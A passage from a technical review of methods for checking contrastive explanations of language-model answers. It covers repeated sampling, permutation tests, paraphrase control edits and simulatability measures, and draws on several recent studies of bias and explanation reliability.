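| Trait | Unit masked | Outputs per test | Threshold | Explanations per prompt | Units per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning news articles | word | 10 | 5 of 10 | 3.06, 4.77 | 1.12, 1.04 |
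| Toxic text | word | 100 | 5 of 100 | 5.00, 4.43 | 1.08, 1.15 |
| Negative stories | sentence | 10 | average of zero | 2.47, 2.40 | 2.16, 2.22 |

The extra sampling requires many more model outputs. A ten-word headline takes 110 outputs before the algorithm tries any combination, whereas CELL needed about 20 to 30 calls for a short question. For toxicity, a ten-word prompt would take 1,100 outputs.

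Ten outputs per test are also too few when the original rate is close to the threshold. For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", each model wrote right-leaning articles 8 times out of 10. An edit counts as an explanation if it reduces that number to 4 or fewer. Suppose the true rate is 60% and no edit has any effect. Each masked version still has a 17% chance of producing 4 or fewer right-leaning articles, so a ten-word headline has an 84% chance of yielding at least one false explanation. If the true rate is 80%, that chance is only 6%. A result of 8 out of 10 isn't enough to distinguish the two cases reliably, because a true rate of 60% gives 8 or more about one time in six. With 100 outputs per test and the threshold still at half, the chance of a false explanation at a true rate of 60% would fall from 84% to about 16%.

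Judged this way, LLaMA's explanation of its articles is weaker than OLMo's. Masking "RFK" brought LLaMA's count down to 3. If the true rate was 60%, there would be a 43% chance of at least one count that low among ten edits that had no effect. For OLMo, masking "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation" brought the count to 0, and masking "challenges" or "to" brought it to 1. Chance is very unlikely to explain all five results. But it would be strange if the preposition "to" made an article right-leaning, and the model may have been reacting to the underscores in the middle of the headline. More samples can't show whether it was, because they would only confirm that the masked headline gives different articles.

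Toxic outputs are much rarer, so finding a cause takes many samples. OLMo's rate on the 1,000 prompts that Goethals and colleagues tested was 0.6%, though a few prompts led to toxic text far more often. LLaMA produced toxic text 27 times in 100 on a prompt that began "That it's led by a" and went on to mention Trump, while OLMo did so 3 times.

A prompt about a Breitbart article on the Confederate flag scored 6 in 100 with OLMo. If that was its true rate, an edit with no effect would still score 4 or fewer about 28% of the time, so crossing the threshold is weak evidence that an edit changed anything. The five explanations the algorithm returned scored 0 or 1, and an edit with no effect would score that low less than 2% of the time.

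For stories, the algorithm masked whole sentences. One long prompt used dog ownership to argue about rights, and LLaMA's continuations had an average negative sentiment of 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. Masking two sentences together, one about infringing dog ownership and one about coercion against a person's dog, brought the average to zero. The explanation needed both sentences, so a search that changed one sentence at a time and looked for an immediate effect would have missed it.

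Goethals and colleagues also ran follow-up tests with new outputs, so luck in the original search can't explain their results. In the most convincing test, they took the 20 words that had appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in the headlines. From 21,382 unused headlines, they selected the 100 richest in these words and another 100 at random. They also made a version of the first group that replaced the 20 words with synonyms suggested by ChatGPT, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu". OLMo then wrote articles from all three groups.

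| Headlines | Right-leaning articles |
|---|---|
| Containing the identified words | 49.8% |
| Chosen at random | 38.3% |
| Containing synonyms of the identified words | 31.4% |

The difference between the first two rows would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But headlines that mention Netanyahu also differ in subject from headlines in general, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of the words. The synonyms keep the subject roughly the same, and the rate still fell by 18 points, so the wording evidently matters. Part of the fall may be due to the rewriting itself, though, because the study didn't include a comparison with headlines in which synonyms replaced 20 other words.

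The other two follow-up tests are weaker. For toxicity, Goethals and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new prompts, each based on five words. The prompts led to toxic output 3.0% of the time when the words came from the explanations, and 2.3% when they came from the toxic prompts in general. If each figure comes from 100 prompts with the spread that the paper reports, the difference has a standard error of about 2 points, three times its size. For the stories, paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations reduced average negative sentiment from 0.39 to 0.28, while paraphrasing random sentences reduced it to 0.31. Nearly three quarters of the reduction therefore didn't depend on choosing sentences from the explanations, although 31.6% of the random sentences also appeared in an explanation.

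Goethals and colleagues call their explanations "correct", meaning that the elements they identify do cause the outputs to have the trait. The headline test supports this for the 20 words taken together but not for each explanation, because PCE-1 accepts an explanation based on the same outputs it used to find it. Sampling the winning edit again would fix this with little extra computation.

### Comparing two sets of responses

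A prompt-counterfactual explanation requires a trait and a classifier for it. Rauba and colleagues instead test whether an edit changed the responses in any way that an embedding captures. They first proposed this method, *distribution-based perturbation analysis*, in 2024. It has four steps.

1. Sample k responses to the original prompt and k to the edited one.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of original responses, which represents the noise floor, and of every pair made up of one original response and one response to the edited prompt.
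3. Calculate a number T for how far these two collections of similarities differ. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
4. Pool all 2k responses, divide them at random into two groups of k, and recompute T. After B such divisions, the p-value is (1 + the number of divisions with a T at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

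The random divisions show how large T would be if the choice of prompt made no difference to the responses. The method shuffles responses rather than similarities because the similarities aren't independent. Twenty responses from each prompt give 590 similarities, but these come from only 40 responses, so treating them as 590 separate observations would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

Three responses to each prompt are too few for the test to reach significance at the usual level of 0.05. Suppose all three responses to the original prompt recommend rest and all three responses to the edited prompt recommend exercise. There are 20 ways to divide the six responses into two groups of three, one for each prompt. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped separate the recommendations perfectly, so the p-value is about 2/20, or 0.10. With five responses to each prompt,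 a perfect separation would give a p-value of 2/252, or about 0.008.

The test assumes that if the edit has no effect, all 2k responses are interchangeable. A user would violate this assumption by including the response that the search found, or by collecting one set before a model update and the other after it. The user can easily avoid both problems by sampling new responses for the test and alternating between the prompts.

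The test can also miss a large change when responses to the original prompt vary. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to see a doctor in half of its responses and to wait in the other half, and an edit makes it recommend a doctor every time. Two responses to the original prompt agree half the time, and so do a response to the original prompt and a response to the edited one. The two sets of similarities are the same, so T is close to zero and the test misses the change. Swapping the prompts' roles would reveal it, since responses to the edited prompt always agree with one another. An investigator should therefore run the test in both directions or count how often each prompt leads to each recommendation.

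Testing every edit that a search tries brings back the earlier problem, because 50 tests of edits that have no effect, each at the 0.05 level, have the same 92% chance of at least one false positive. Rauba and colleagues suggest the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the level by the number of tests. For 50 edits the level becomes 0.001, which takes at least 999 random divisions to reach. By their formula, keeping an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would also take about 2.2 times as many responses per edit. Running the search without tests and then testing only the winning edit on fresh responses takes much less computation and needs no correction.

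Rauba and colleagues' main experiment tested role instructions on nine models. Four of the eight roles were medical, and only the other four should have made a difference. The counts that follow are of results with a p-value below 0.05.

| Models | Medical roles | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Seven smaller models | 7 of 28 | 6 of 28 |

Chance alone would produce three or four such results in 72 tests, and there are 18, so many of the effects must be real. The two larger models fit the expectation fairly well, while the smaller ones reacted to medical roles about as often as to the others. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust. They may be right, but the zero in the first row depends on the embedding model, since three others detected a shift for the medical roles. Two of the smaller models also showed no significant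 effect for any role, which could mean that the instruction doesn't affect their responses or that the responses vary too much for the test to detect an effect.

In a second experiment, the models gave advice on heart disease for invented patients. Some edits, such as a new name for the patient, should leave the advice unchanged, while others, such as a different cholesterol level, should alter it. Rauba and colleagues compared how often the test found a change after the second kind of edit with how often it found one after the first. Phi-3 did best when they accepted a false alarm rate of 1%, and Mistral-7B did best at 5%. This experiment tests the model more than an explanation, but it shows that a significant difference can reveal a fault in the model, as when the advice reliably changes with the patient's name.

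The test finds fewer significant effects in long prompts. When Rauba and colleagues varied the prompt's length from 100 to 900 tokens, at least two of the four non-medical roles had a significant effect at most of the lengths up to 500, but none did at 800 or 900. The instruction may have lost its influence in the longer text, or its effect may have become too small to detect with the number of responses they sampled. An investigator who finds no significant difference after editing a long document therefore can't conclude that the edit had no effect, but she can report how large an effect her sample would probably have detected.

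## Whether the content of the edit or any rewording changed the answer

Repeated sampling can show that an edited prompt reliably gets different responses, but not which feature of the edit is responsible. Changing "he" to "she" in a medical question tells the model that the patient is a woman, but it also changes the wording, and a model's answer often changes with rewording that a person would ignore. If any rewording of the question would have changed the answer as often, it is misleading to say that the model answered as it did because the patient was a man.

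### Several changes in one edit

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, describe this problem in terms of causal inference, where a *treatment* is whatever an experimenter changes to see its effect. A *compound treatment* changes several things at once. An investigator who wants to know how a patient's gender affects a model's answer can't change the gender alone, because the model's only input is text. She has to change the wording too, for example by swapping the pronouns or writing "patient gender: female".

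*Treatment variation irrelevance* is the assumption that every version of a treatment has the same outcome. In a drug trial, it might mean that a tablet works equally well with water or with juice. For a language model, write Y(a, k) for the answer when the prompt expresses the attribute a in the wording k. The assumption is then that

> Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′)

for any two wordings k and k′ that express a. If this is false, "the effect of gender" has no single value, because it depends on the wordings that the investigator happened to compare.

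One remedy is to express the same change in many ways and check that the effect stays the same. Yang and colleagues instead test whether the edit changes the answer more than a harmless rewording does. For each prompt, they have GPT-5.2 write a control edit, a paraphrase that changes nearly the same share of tokens as the edit under study. The model has up to 50 attempts to match that share to within half a percentage point. If it fails, they keep the closest attempt that doesn't exceed that share.

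Larger paraphrases change more answers. On two of the three medical questions tested, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 5–6% of cases when 5% of the tokens were paraphrased, and in 13–14% when 60% were. A one-word edit would therefore seem to have little effect if it were compared with a paraphrase of the whole prompt. As a simpler control, they put a fixed, irrelevant sentence in front of the prompt, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment."

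They then compare the two changes prompt by prompt. If d is the divergence between the model's answer probabilities before and after a change, the quantity of interest for prompt i is

> Δᵢ = d(original, edited) − d(original, control).

A paired test checks whether the average Δ is above zero. Pairing helps because the model's answer to some prompts is uncertain, so almost any change affects it. Such a prompt raises both divergences, and subtracting one from the other removes much of this shared increase.

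### Effects that disappear beside a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues first swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam questions from MedQA, leaving out questions where gender is medically relevant. They used two versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
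| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

For the smaller model, about 137 answers changed after the gender swap and 130 after the paraphrase, so the first number alone doesn't show that the model was biased. For the larger model, the gender swap changed more answers than the paraphrase did, but only by about 13. Similar totals don't rule out an effect of gender on some questions, since the two edits may have changed the answers to different ones.

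Their main experiment reanalyses MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. The original study concluded that changes of gender and style influence models more than they influence human experts. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B decide whether each patient can manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they need resources such as laboratory tests. Four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change give 120 tests. Only five were significant after a correction for multiple tests, and all five concern the effect of expressive language, such as added exclamations and "really", on the 8B model.

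Yang and colleagues also compared each edit with repeated samples from the unedited prompt. The table gives the number of questions, out of three, on which each edit had a significant effect.

| Edit | Against repeated sampling (8B, 70B) | Against a paraphrase (8B, 70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Swap gender | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Remove gender | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Add uncertainty ("maybe", "I think") | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
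| Add expressive language | 3, 3 | 2, 0 |

Of the 14 effects that exceeded sampling variation, 12 did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. An investigator who had only resampled the original prompt would have attributed all 14 to the edits' content. However, some of the drop from 14 effects to 2 may be due to the tests. The test against repeated sampling checks whether two sets of answers differ at all. The paraphrase test checks whether one difference is larger than another, which is harder to show with 100 cases. The two tests also use different statistics. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes.

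The choice of control also matters. On the question about managing at home, expressive language changed the smaller model's answer 26 percentage points more often than the fixed sentence did, but only 17 points more often than the paraphrase did. The fixed sentence is a weak control here because the expressive versions typically changed over half of the tokens. The paraphrases often changed too few tokens as well. When the target was to change more than 20% of tokens, only 43 of 196 came within the tolerance, and the rest fell short by an average of 27 points. This shortfall can't explain why most effects disappeared, but it may have inflated the effect of expressive language. The inflation was probably small, because half of the paraphrases matched to expressive versions reached at least 97% of their target.

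A test that finds so few effects may be too strict. To check, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answers changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger, and the effect was significant on every measure. Raising the patient's age by one year had almost no effect on the answers to the same question. These checks show that the method detects very large effects, but not that it would detect a modest effect in 100 cases.

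Better evidence that it can find small effects comes from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3 models whether the subject of each of 4,472 biographies was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gender. The larger model, Qwen3-32B, changed its answer in only 0.7 percentage points more cases than after a paraphrase. To measure the direction of the change, they fitted the equation

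> y(edited) − y(control) = β·d + error,

where y is the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse", and d is +1 when the swap makes the subject female and −1 when it makes him male. They estimated β at about −0.5. For a biography on which the model was evenly divided, that would lower the chance of "professor" from 50% to about 38%. Few answers changed because the model was seldom evenly divided.

### Why divergences detect more than flips

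A flip rate counts only changes in the preferred answer. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, while a paraphrase lowers it to 93%. Neither changes the preferred answer, so the flip rate is zero for both. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.021 for the edit and 0.001 for the paraphrase. If this difference recurs across many prompts, a paired test will detect it.

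In Yang and colleagues' simulations, divergences detected moderate effects that flip rates nearly always missed. The gap was widest when a model gave the same answer to 99 of 100 prompts. The same pattern appeared in real data. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the gender effect in Qwen3-8B was significant by Jensen–Shannon divergence (p = 0.00002) but not by flip rate (p = 0.09).

But a divergence measures the size of a change, not its direction, and this weakens another of Yang and colleagues' results. DiscrimEval is a set of decision scenarios in which a model recommends yes or no for people of different ages, races and genders. On Llama 3.1 70B, describing a person as Black rather than white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 across 70 scenarios, enough to move a 50% chance to 73%. Yet in tests comparing the size of the changes, none of the 14 demographic changes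 differed significantly from a paraphrase on any measure. If paraphrases raise the log-odds in half of the scenarios and lower them by as much in the other half, they can match the demographic edit in size while having no average effect. The demographic edit would then reflect a consistent preference, while the paraphrases would produce only noise. Yang and colleagues report the average shift for the demographic edits but not for the paraphrases, so their result doesn't rule this out.

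They also repeated a study of pain treatment in which GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, had denied treatment more often to some groups than to others. Five of 28 comparisons between groups were significant, and for four of those, a matching paraphrase also had a significant effect. This is weak evidence against bias, because two effects can both be significant and still differ in size and direction. In their directional test, which is more relevant, they used white patients as the reference and found no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian patients beyond the effect of a paraphrase, but they had only 50 cases.

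### A control edit for free text

The divergences require a fixed list of answers and the probability of each, so they don't apply to free text. An investigator can instead sample responses and count how many have a particular trait. Rauba and colleagues' test already compares repeated free-text responses to an original prompt with those to an edited one. Adding a control edit to this test gives an experiment with three arms.

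Suppose a user writes, "My knee has hurt for a month. Can I keep running?", and a chatbot tells her to see a doctor. A search shows that the chatbot tells her to rest if "a month" is changed to "two days". The control edit changes "a month" to "four weeks". Both edits replace the same two of the eleven words, an edit distance of about 0.18. The investigator sends each prompt 50 times and counts the responses that recommend a doctor. The table gives invented results for three chatbots.

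| | Unedited ("a month") | Control edit ("four weeks") | Explanatory edit ("two days") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 44 | 41 | 14 |
| Chatbot B | 44 | 17 | 14 |
| Chatbot C | 44 | 30 | 14 |

Without the middle column, the three chatbots look identical. For A, rewording the duration lowers the rate by 6 percentage points and shortening it lowers the rate by a further 54, so the pain having lasted a month is a good explanation. For B, "four weeks" has nearly the same effect as "two days". The difference between them is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −12 to 24, so the duration may still have some influence, but there is little evidence for it. For C, the wording accounts for 28 points and the duration for about 32.

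If the trait has a numerical score, such as how cautious the advice is, the investigator should compare average scores rather than the number of responses above a threshold. The count can miss small shifts, just as flip rates can miss changes in probability. If she doesn't know which trait to look for, she can apply Rauba and colleagues' test to the responses to the two edited prompts.

An evaluation needs several control edits because paraphrases differ in their effects. Suppose these effects have a standard deviation of 10 points. With fifty responses to one paraphrase, the estimate of the average effect of rewording has a standard error of about 11 points. With five responses to each of ten paraphrases, the standard error falls to about 6 points for the same number of calls to the model. A permutation test must then keep all responses to a prompt together when shuffling prompts between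 the arms, because responses to the same prompt resemble one another.

The search can also select an edit whose effect is an accident of wording, and fresh samples don't solve this problem. Suppose meaning has no influence and the wording of each of 50 edits shifts the rate by a random amount, again with a standard deviation of 10 points. The largest upward shift would average about 22 points. Even a perfectly accurate search would find this edit, and its effect would be reproducible and larger than that of almost any single paraphrase. The investigator should therefore reword the explanatory edit as well, for example as "48 hours" or "since the day before yesterday". If these versions have the same effect, she can rule out an accident of wording.

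Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, make a similar comparison for a single yes-or-no question. They asked Llama 3 8B whether "RA Fisher", a statistician, was great, and it said yes 87.0% of the time, compared with 94.8% when they wrote "R.A. Fisher". They drew 168,700 responses to each question, so the difference is certainly real. However, one description of the experiment also changes "great" to "a great man", so the full stops may not explain the whole difference.

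Their test lets the user list questions that she regards as equivalent. It estimates the rate of "yes" for a sample of them and finds the one closest to the rate for the edited question. The edit counts as a real change only if the gap

> T = minⱼ |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|

exceeds a chosen margin, where p̂ⱼ is the estimated rate for the j-th equivalent question and p̂′ the rate for the edited one. With this test, adding full stops to "RA" seldom counted as a change. Replacing "statistician" with "eugenicist" still did, and so did "geneticist" when there were enough responses. Comparing an edit with the most extreme paraphrase also offers some protection against the search's habit of picking extreme edits.

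The test is far too expensive for routine use. Its guarantee against false alarms required at least two million responses, and the whole experiment used over 20 million and cost about $200 on a small model. Much of the expense comes from using cautious mathematical bounds and trying to detect gaps of a few percentage points. A study of contrastive explanations could reduce the cost by looking for larger gaps and accepting a less formal guarantee.

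### What the control should be for CELL

For CELL, the easiest control would be another infill by T5. The software could mask a random piece of the prompt, let T5 fill it, and repeat until the new prompt is as far from the original as the contrastive prompt. It would have to measure the distance on the finished text, because T5 can add words, delete words or put the same words back.

Comparing the contrastive prompt with random infills tests whether the words that the search changed matter more than other words in the prompt. This is useful, but it doesn't separate the effect of content from the effect of wording, because a random infill usually changes the meaning, as when "way" became "price". If most infills change the question, they will change the answer too, and a genuine explanation may look no better than the random infills.

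To test whether the content of an edit changed the answer, the control should be a paraphrase of the same words that were edited, as "four weeks" was. A paraphrase elsewhere in the prompt is a weaker control, since models may be more sensitive to wording in some places than in others. A paraphrase of the same size as the edit may also be hard to find. The three-word pieces in *CELL your Model* lead to edits of three or four words, and a short question may have few rewordings of that size that keep its meaning. Single-word pieces make it easier to match the size of the edit.

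An edit that makes a prompt unnatural needs a different control. Goethals and colleagues' searches include a partial one, because every masked prompt contains underscores. If the underscores alone changed the articles, masking an unimportant word should change them about as much as masking an important one. However, a gap in the middle of a phrase may be more disruptive than one at the end. Replacing the word with a neutral one that fits the grammar would avoid this problem.

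In the "play dough" example from IBM's tutorial, CELL deleted "What" as well as changing the topic. The right control is to delete "What" but keep "popular activities". If the model still answers "play dough", the broken grammar did not change the answer. If it doesn't, the investigator can restore "What" in the contrastive prompt to test whether changing the topic alone changes the answer.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, regenerate the whole text instead of editing it. They specify how concepts such as a job applicant's race influence one another and the resulting CV. To create a pair, they change one concept, update the concepts that depend on it, and have a language model write the text again from the same template and author persona. Both texts should then read naturally. The model may still word other sentences differently, so this reduces incidental changes but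 doesn't eliminate them. The method also needs a causal model of the text, which nobody has for an arbitrary question to a chatbot. Its main use is to create test cases for explanation methods.

### Who decides that two prompts mean the same

A control edit is useful only if it preserves meaning, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it does. Acharyya and colleagues treat "statistician" and "biostatistician" as equivalent, which is fine for most questions about Fisher's greatness but would not be for a question about his publications. One of Yang and colleagues' paraphrases changes "a somewhat intense ache" to "a fairly intense ache", which a doctor might read as slightly worse. Yang and colleagues accept that no rewording of a medical description is certain to keep its meaning.

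A control that alters the meaning tends to change more answers, so the explanatory edit also has to change more answers to stand out. An investigator may then miss a real effect of content, but is unlikely to find one that doesn't exist. A control that changes too little makes the explanatory edit look more important than it is.

In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) rate each edit by how much reason it gives to change the answer, rather than by how much it changes the meaning. The scale runs from 0, for an edit that gives no reason to change the answer, to 3, for one that clearly supports a different answer. Two people who rated the same edits to questions agreed well (a weighted kappa of 0.855, where 1 is perfect agreement) and disagreed mostly about the middle of the scale. An LLM judge's ratings correlated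 with the main annotator's at 0.885, while cosine distance between embeddings had almost no correlation with them. Embedding similarity is therefore a poor way to choose control edits, at least of this kind.

The control matters because four small models often changed more than 20% of their answers even after edits rated 0. Le and colleagues subtracted this rate from the flip rate for edits rated 3, and the difference ranged from 12.6 to 68.5 percentage points across models and datasets. But their scale relies on multiple-choice questions, where a rater can see which option an edit supports. For advice about a knee, a rater would have to decide what good advice depends on, which may be what the user wants to find out.

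An evaluator can avoid having to settle these disagreements in advance by printing the control edits beside the explanation and giving the results for each one. A reader who thinks "fairly" is worse than "somewhat" can then ignore that control and look at the others.

### When the wording is the explanation

Yang and colleagues subtract a model's sensitivity to wording because they want to know whether it responds to gender or race. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot gave a particular answer may have no reason to do so. If Llama 3 answers yes more often to "R.A. Fisher" than to "RA Fisher", the punctuation is part of the reason for its answers. Likewise, the synonym experiment on headlines was evidence that particular words mattered, whereas a study of the headlines' subject matter would have treated the effect of those words as noise.

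The same edit can be a treatment in one study and a control in another. Adding "I think" to a list of symptoms leaves the symptoms unchanged, so a study of medical content could use it as a control. But it also shows that the patient is unsure, and a careful doctor might respond to that. MedPerturb includes such edits to test whether style affects treatment decisions.

The wording of the explanation has to change. For chatbot B, "it recommended a doctor because you wrote 'a month'" is accurate, but "because the pain had lasted a month" is misleading, since the chatbot recommended a doctor much less often when the user wrote "four weeks". The accurate explanation may do little to help the user decide whether to run, except by giving them a reason to trust the advice less. The developer learns that the chatbot's medical advice depends on how the same length of time is worded, which is a fault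 worth fixing.

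## Whether the explanation helps to predict the model's other answers

A user who is told that a chatbot sent her to a doctor because her knee had hurt for a month will probably expect the same advice about a shoulder that has hurt for six weeks, and different advice about one that has hurt since yesterday. She assumes that the explanation also applies to other prompts. This is the claim of scope, one of the five claims that a reader may take from a contrastive explanation. To test it, an evaluator has to collect the model's responses to other prompts and check whether the explanation helped anyone predict them, because more samples from the two original prompts can't establish it.

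*Simulatability* is how well an observer who has read an explanation predicts the model's responses to other prompts. Luss and colleagues did not test CELL on people this way, arguing that people can't predict a language model's response. That is true of the exact wording, since even two samples from the model for the same prompt seldom match word for word. But a prediction can be much less specific and still be useful.

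### Precision and generality

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that models write in ordinary language. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich containing bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. This sensible explanation would lead a reader to expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered no when asked.

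The test works as follows. An observer reads an input, the model's answer and its explanation e. For a new input x′, the observer either infers an answer h(x′) or decides that the explanation doesn't settle the matter, in which case x′ is *unsimulatable*. If C is the set of new inputs that the explanation does settle, then

Precision is the share of inputs x′ in C for which the model's answer is h(x′), and generality is 1 minus the average similarity between two inputs in C.

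Suppose an observer can use an explanation to infer the model's answers to eight of ten new questions, and six of those inferences are correct. The explanation's precision is 75%, since the other two questions don't count. "All birds can fly" is more general than a remark about eagles because an observer can use it to infer answers to a more varied set of questions. An explanation needs both precision and generality, which were unrelated in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

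The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks with two possible answers each. Precision was 77% to 84% on yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and 85% to 93% on choosing the better of two replies. An observer who guessed would be right about half the time, which makes these figures less impressive. But the measure does detect bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

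They also had people rate how plausible each explanation was. The ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01), although the raters agreed with one another moderately well (0.39). Explanations that people found more convincing therefore did not predict the model's other answers any better, as one would expect from Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness.

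### Narrowing the set of possible responses

When a model has only two possible answers, an observer can predict which one it will give. For free text, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* that the observer only needs to narrow the set of possible responses. Suppose a model explains that its summary of a news article should include the key event, and the next article is about the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics. The observer can infer that the next summary will mention the ceremony, even though she can't predict its wording.

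To turn this into a measurement, they break each explanation into *atomic units*, separate pieces of information such as "the key event" or "quotations". The observer's prediction for a new input x′ is then a set of responses:

> h(x′) = all responses that contain every unit found in both the explanation and x′.

In principle, precision is how often the model's actual response belongs to this set. In practice they give partial credit. They keep only the new inputs that contain all the explanation's units, and for each one calculate

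> precision = (units of the explanation that appear in the response) / (units in the explanation).

A summary that contains four of five units scores 0.8, even though it lies outside the predicted set. An average precision of 0.81 therefore doesn't mean that 81% of predictions come true. If an explanation has five units and each appears independently with probability 0.81, all five appear about 35% of the time.

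For medical advice, the explanation doesn't show which suggestion belongs to which symptom, so Limpijankit and colleagues also sort the units into patient details, which a new question must contain, and suggestions, which the new answer should contain.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 Turbo wrote explanations either before or after its answers. It also wrote the new inputs and split the explanations into units. Student annotators checked the splitting and recorded which units appeared in each new input and response. The table gives figures first for explanations written before the answer, then for those written after it.

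| | News summaries | Medical suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.81, 0.89 | 0.51, 0.59 |
| Generality | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.20, 0.26 |
| New inputs containing every unit | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Explanations split correctly | 96% | 57% |

Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that models explain themselves better on tasks that depend on a skill, such as summarising, than on tasks that depend on stored knowledge. But the medical result is less reliable because GPT-4 Turbo made mistakes in splitting 13 of the 30 medical explanations (last row). It usually missed a detail, and in one case it listed a suspected cause, "possible heat-induced asthma", as a symptom.

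They argue that the model's behaviour, not their method, causes the low precision, because precision rose to 1.00 when they gave the model its original explanation along with the new question. This shows that a model which follows its explanation gets a precision of 1.00, but it doesn't rule out that precision was low because the software missed details in the explanations. For example, a model might recommend an antihistamine because a patient is sneezing and has a history of hay fever, and the software might miss the hay fever. A new question that mentions only sneezing would then count as one that the explanation settles. If the model recommended something else, precision would fall, even though the model hadn't contradicted its explanation. Giving the model the old explanation would hide this problem, because the explanation mentions the hay fever.

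A larger automated run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B produced a similar gap, with precision of 0.66 to 0.93 for news and 0.46 to 0.66 for medical advice. GPT-4 Turbo did the checking in that run, so the similar gap is not independent evidence that the medical figures are right.

The news figures have a different weakness. Nearly any summary of an article mentions its key event, so a reader could predict that mention without an explanation. Limpijankit and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, don't measure how well an observer predicts the model's responses without an explanation. Their precision shows how well the model's later responses fit its explanation, but not how much the explanation improves an observer's predictions.

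These gaps in the experiments don't affect the argument about narrowing. An observer can reasonably predict that a chatbot will recommend a doctor, or will refuse to answer, without knowing any of the words it will use.

### A prediction test for a contrastive pair

Both studies tested explanations in words, which usually state something general. A contrastive pair contains no general rule and no units to extract, so readers have to work out how far it generalises. The test therefore has to measure what readers conclude from the pair.

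In the knee example, an evaluator would first choose the trait to predict, which is whether the response recommends a doctor. Someone who hasn't seen the chatbot's other responses would then write perhaps 20 new prompts of the kind the explanation is supposed to cover. Some would change how long the pain has lasted, and others the joint, the sport or the user's age. The evaluator would send each prompt 30 times and record the fraction r of responses that recommend a doctor. Observers would estimate r for each prompt, and their error would be the average of (q − r)², where q is the estimate.

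Three groups of observers would see different material. The results in the table are invented.

| What the group sees | Average squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompt and response | 0.09 | 30 points |
| The same, plus a random edit of equal size and the response to it | 0.08 | 28 points |
| The same as the top row, plus the contrastive prompt and response | 0.04 | 20 points |

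The middle group is necessary because a pair gives observers a second example of the chatbot's behaviour, and any second example might improve their predictions. In this case, most of the improvement comes from the contrast. Sampling error in r adds less than 0.01 to each group's average, so it doesn't distort the comparison. Observers must give an estimate for every prompt, because otherwise a group could look accurate by answering only the easy ones.

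Comparison with the group that sees only the original prompt and response helps to detect edits that change the question. The pair that replaced "way" with "price" would not improve anyone's predictions, so it would score close to zero even if its effect were perfectly reliable.

The test can also show that a pair misleads readers. For example, readers of the "right-wing conservatism" pair might wrongly conclude that the model avoids only right-wing topics. If some of the new prompts are about the left, those readers will predict the model's answers less accurately than people who never saw the pair.

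An evaluator with no particular trait in mind could mix the model's real response with fake ones and ask observers to pick out the real one, as Chen and colleagues suggest. For a contrastive pair, she could show observers two new prompts that differ in the same way as the original two, along with one response to each, and ask them to match the responses to the prompts. She would again need a comparison group, because readers can often match a response to a prompt by its topic alone.

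No one appears to have run such a test on CELL's explanations. Goethals and colleagues came closest when they used words from many explanations to predict which unseen headlines would lead to right-leaning articles, but their test involved no observers.

Language models could replace people in much of this work. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's inferences agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.49 versus 0.50). However, a strong model may predict well without the explanation, so the test could miss a benefit that the explanation would have for a person.

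### Predicting the effects of edits to real prompts

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made a very large number of prompt edits and tested how well language models predict the results. Their four-step system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in responses to real prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots.

1. Sample 30 responses to each prompt.
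2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses, pick out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them, and write a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. Have Opus propose and test 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. Each edit gets 30 new responses, and a separate model applies the same yes-or-no question to all of them.
4. Have a judge rate from 1 to 10 how well the results support the proposed explanation, and keep those that score at least 8.

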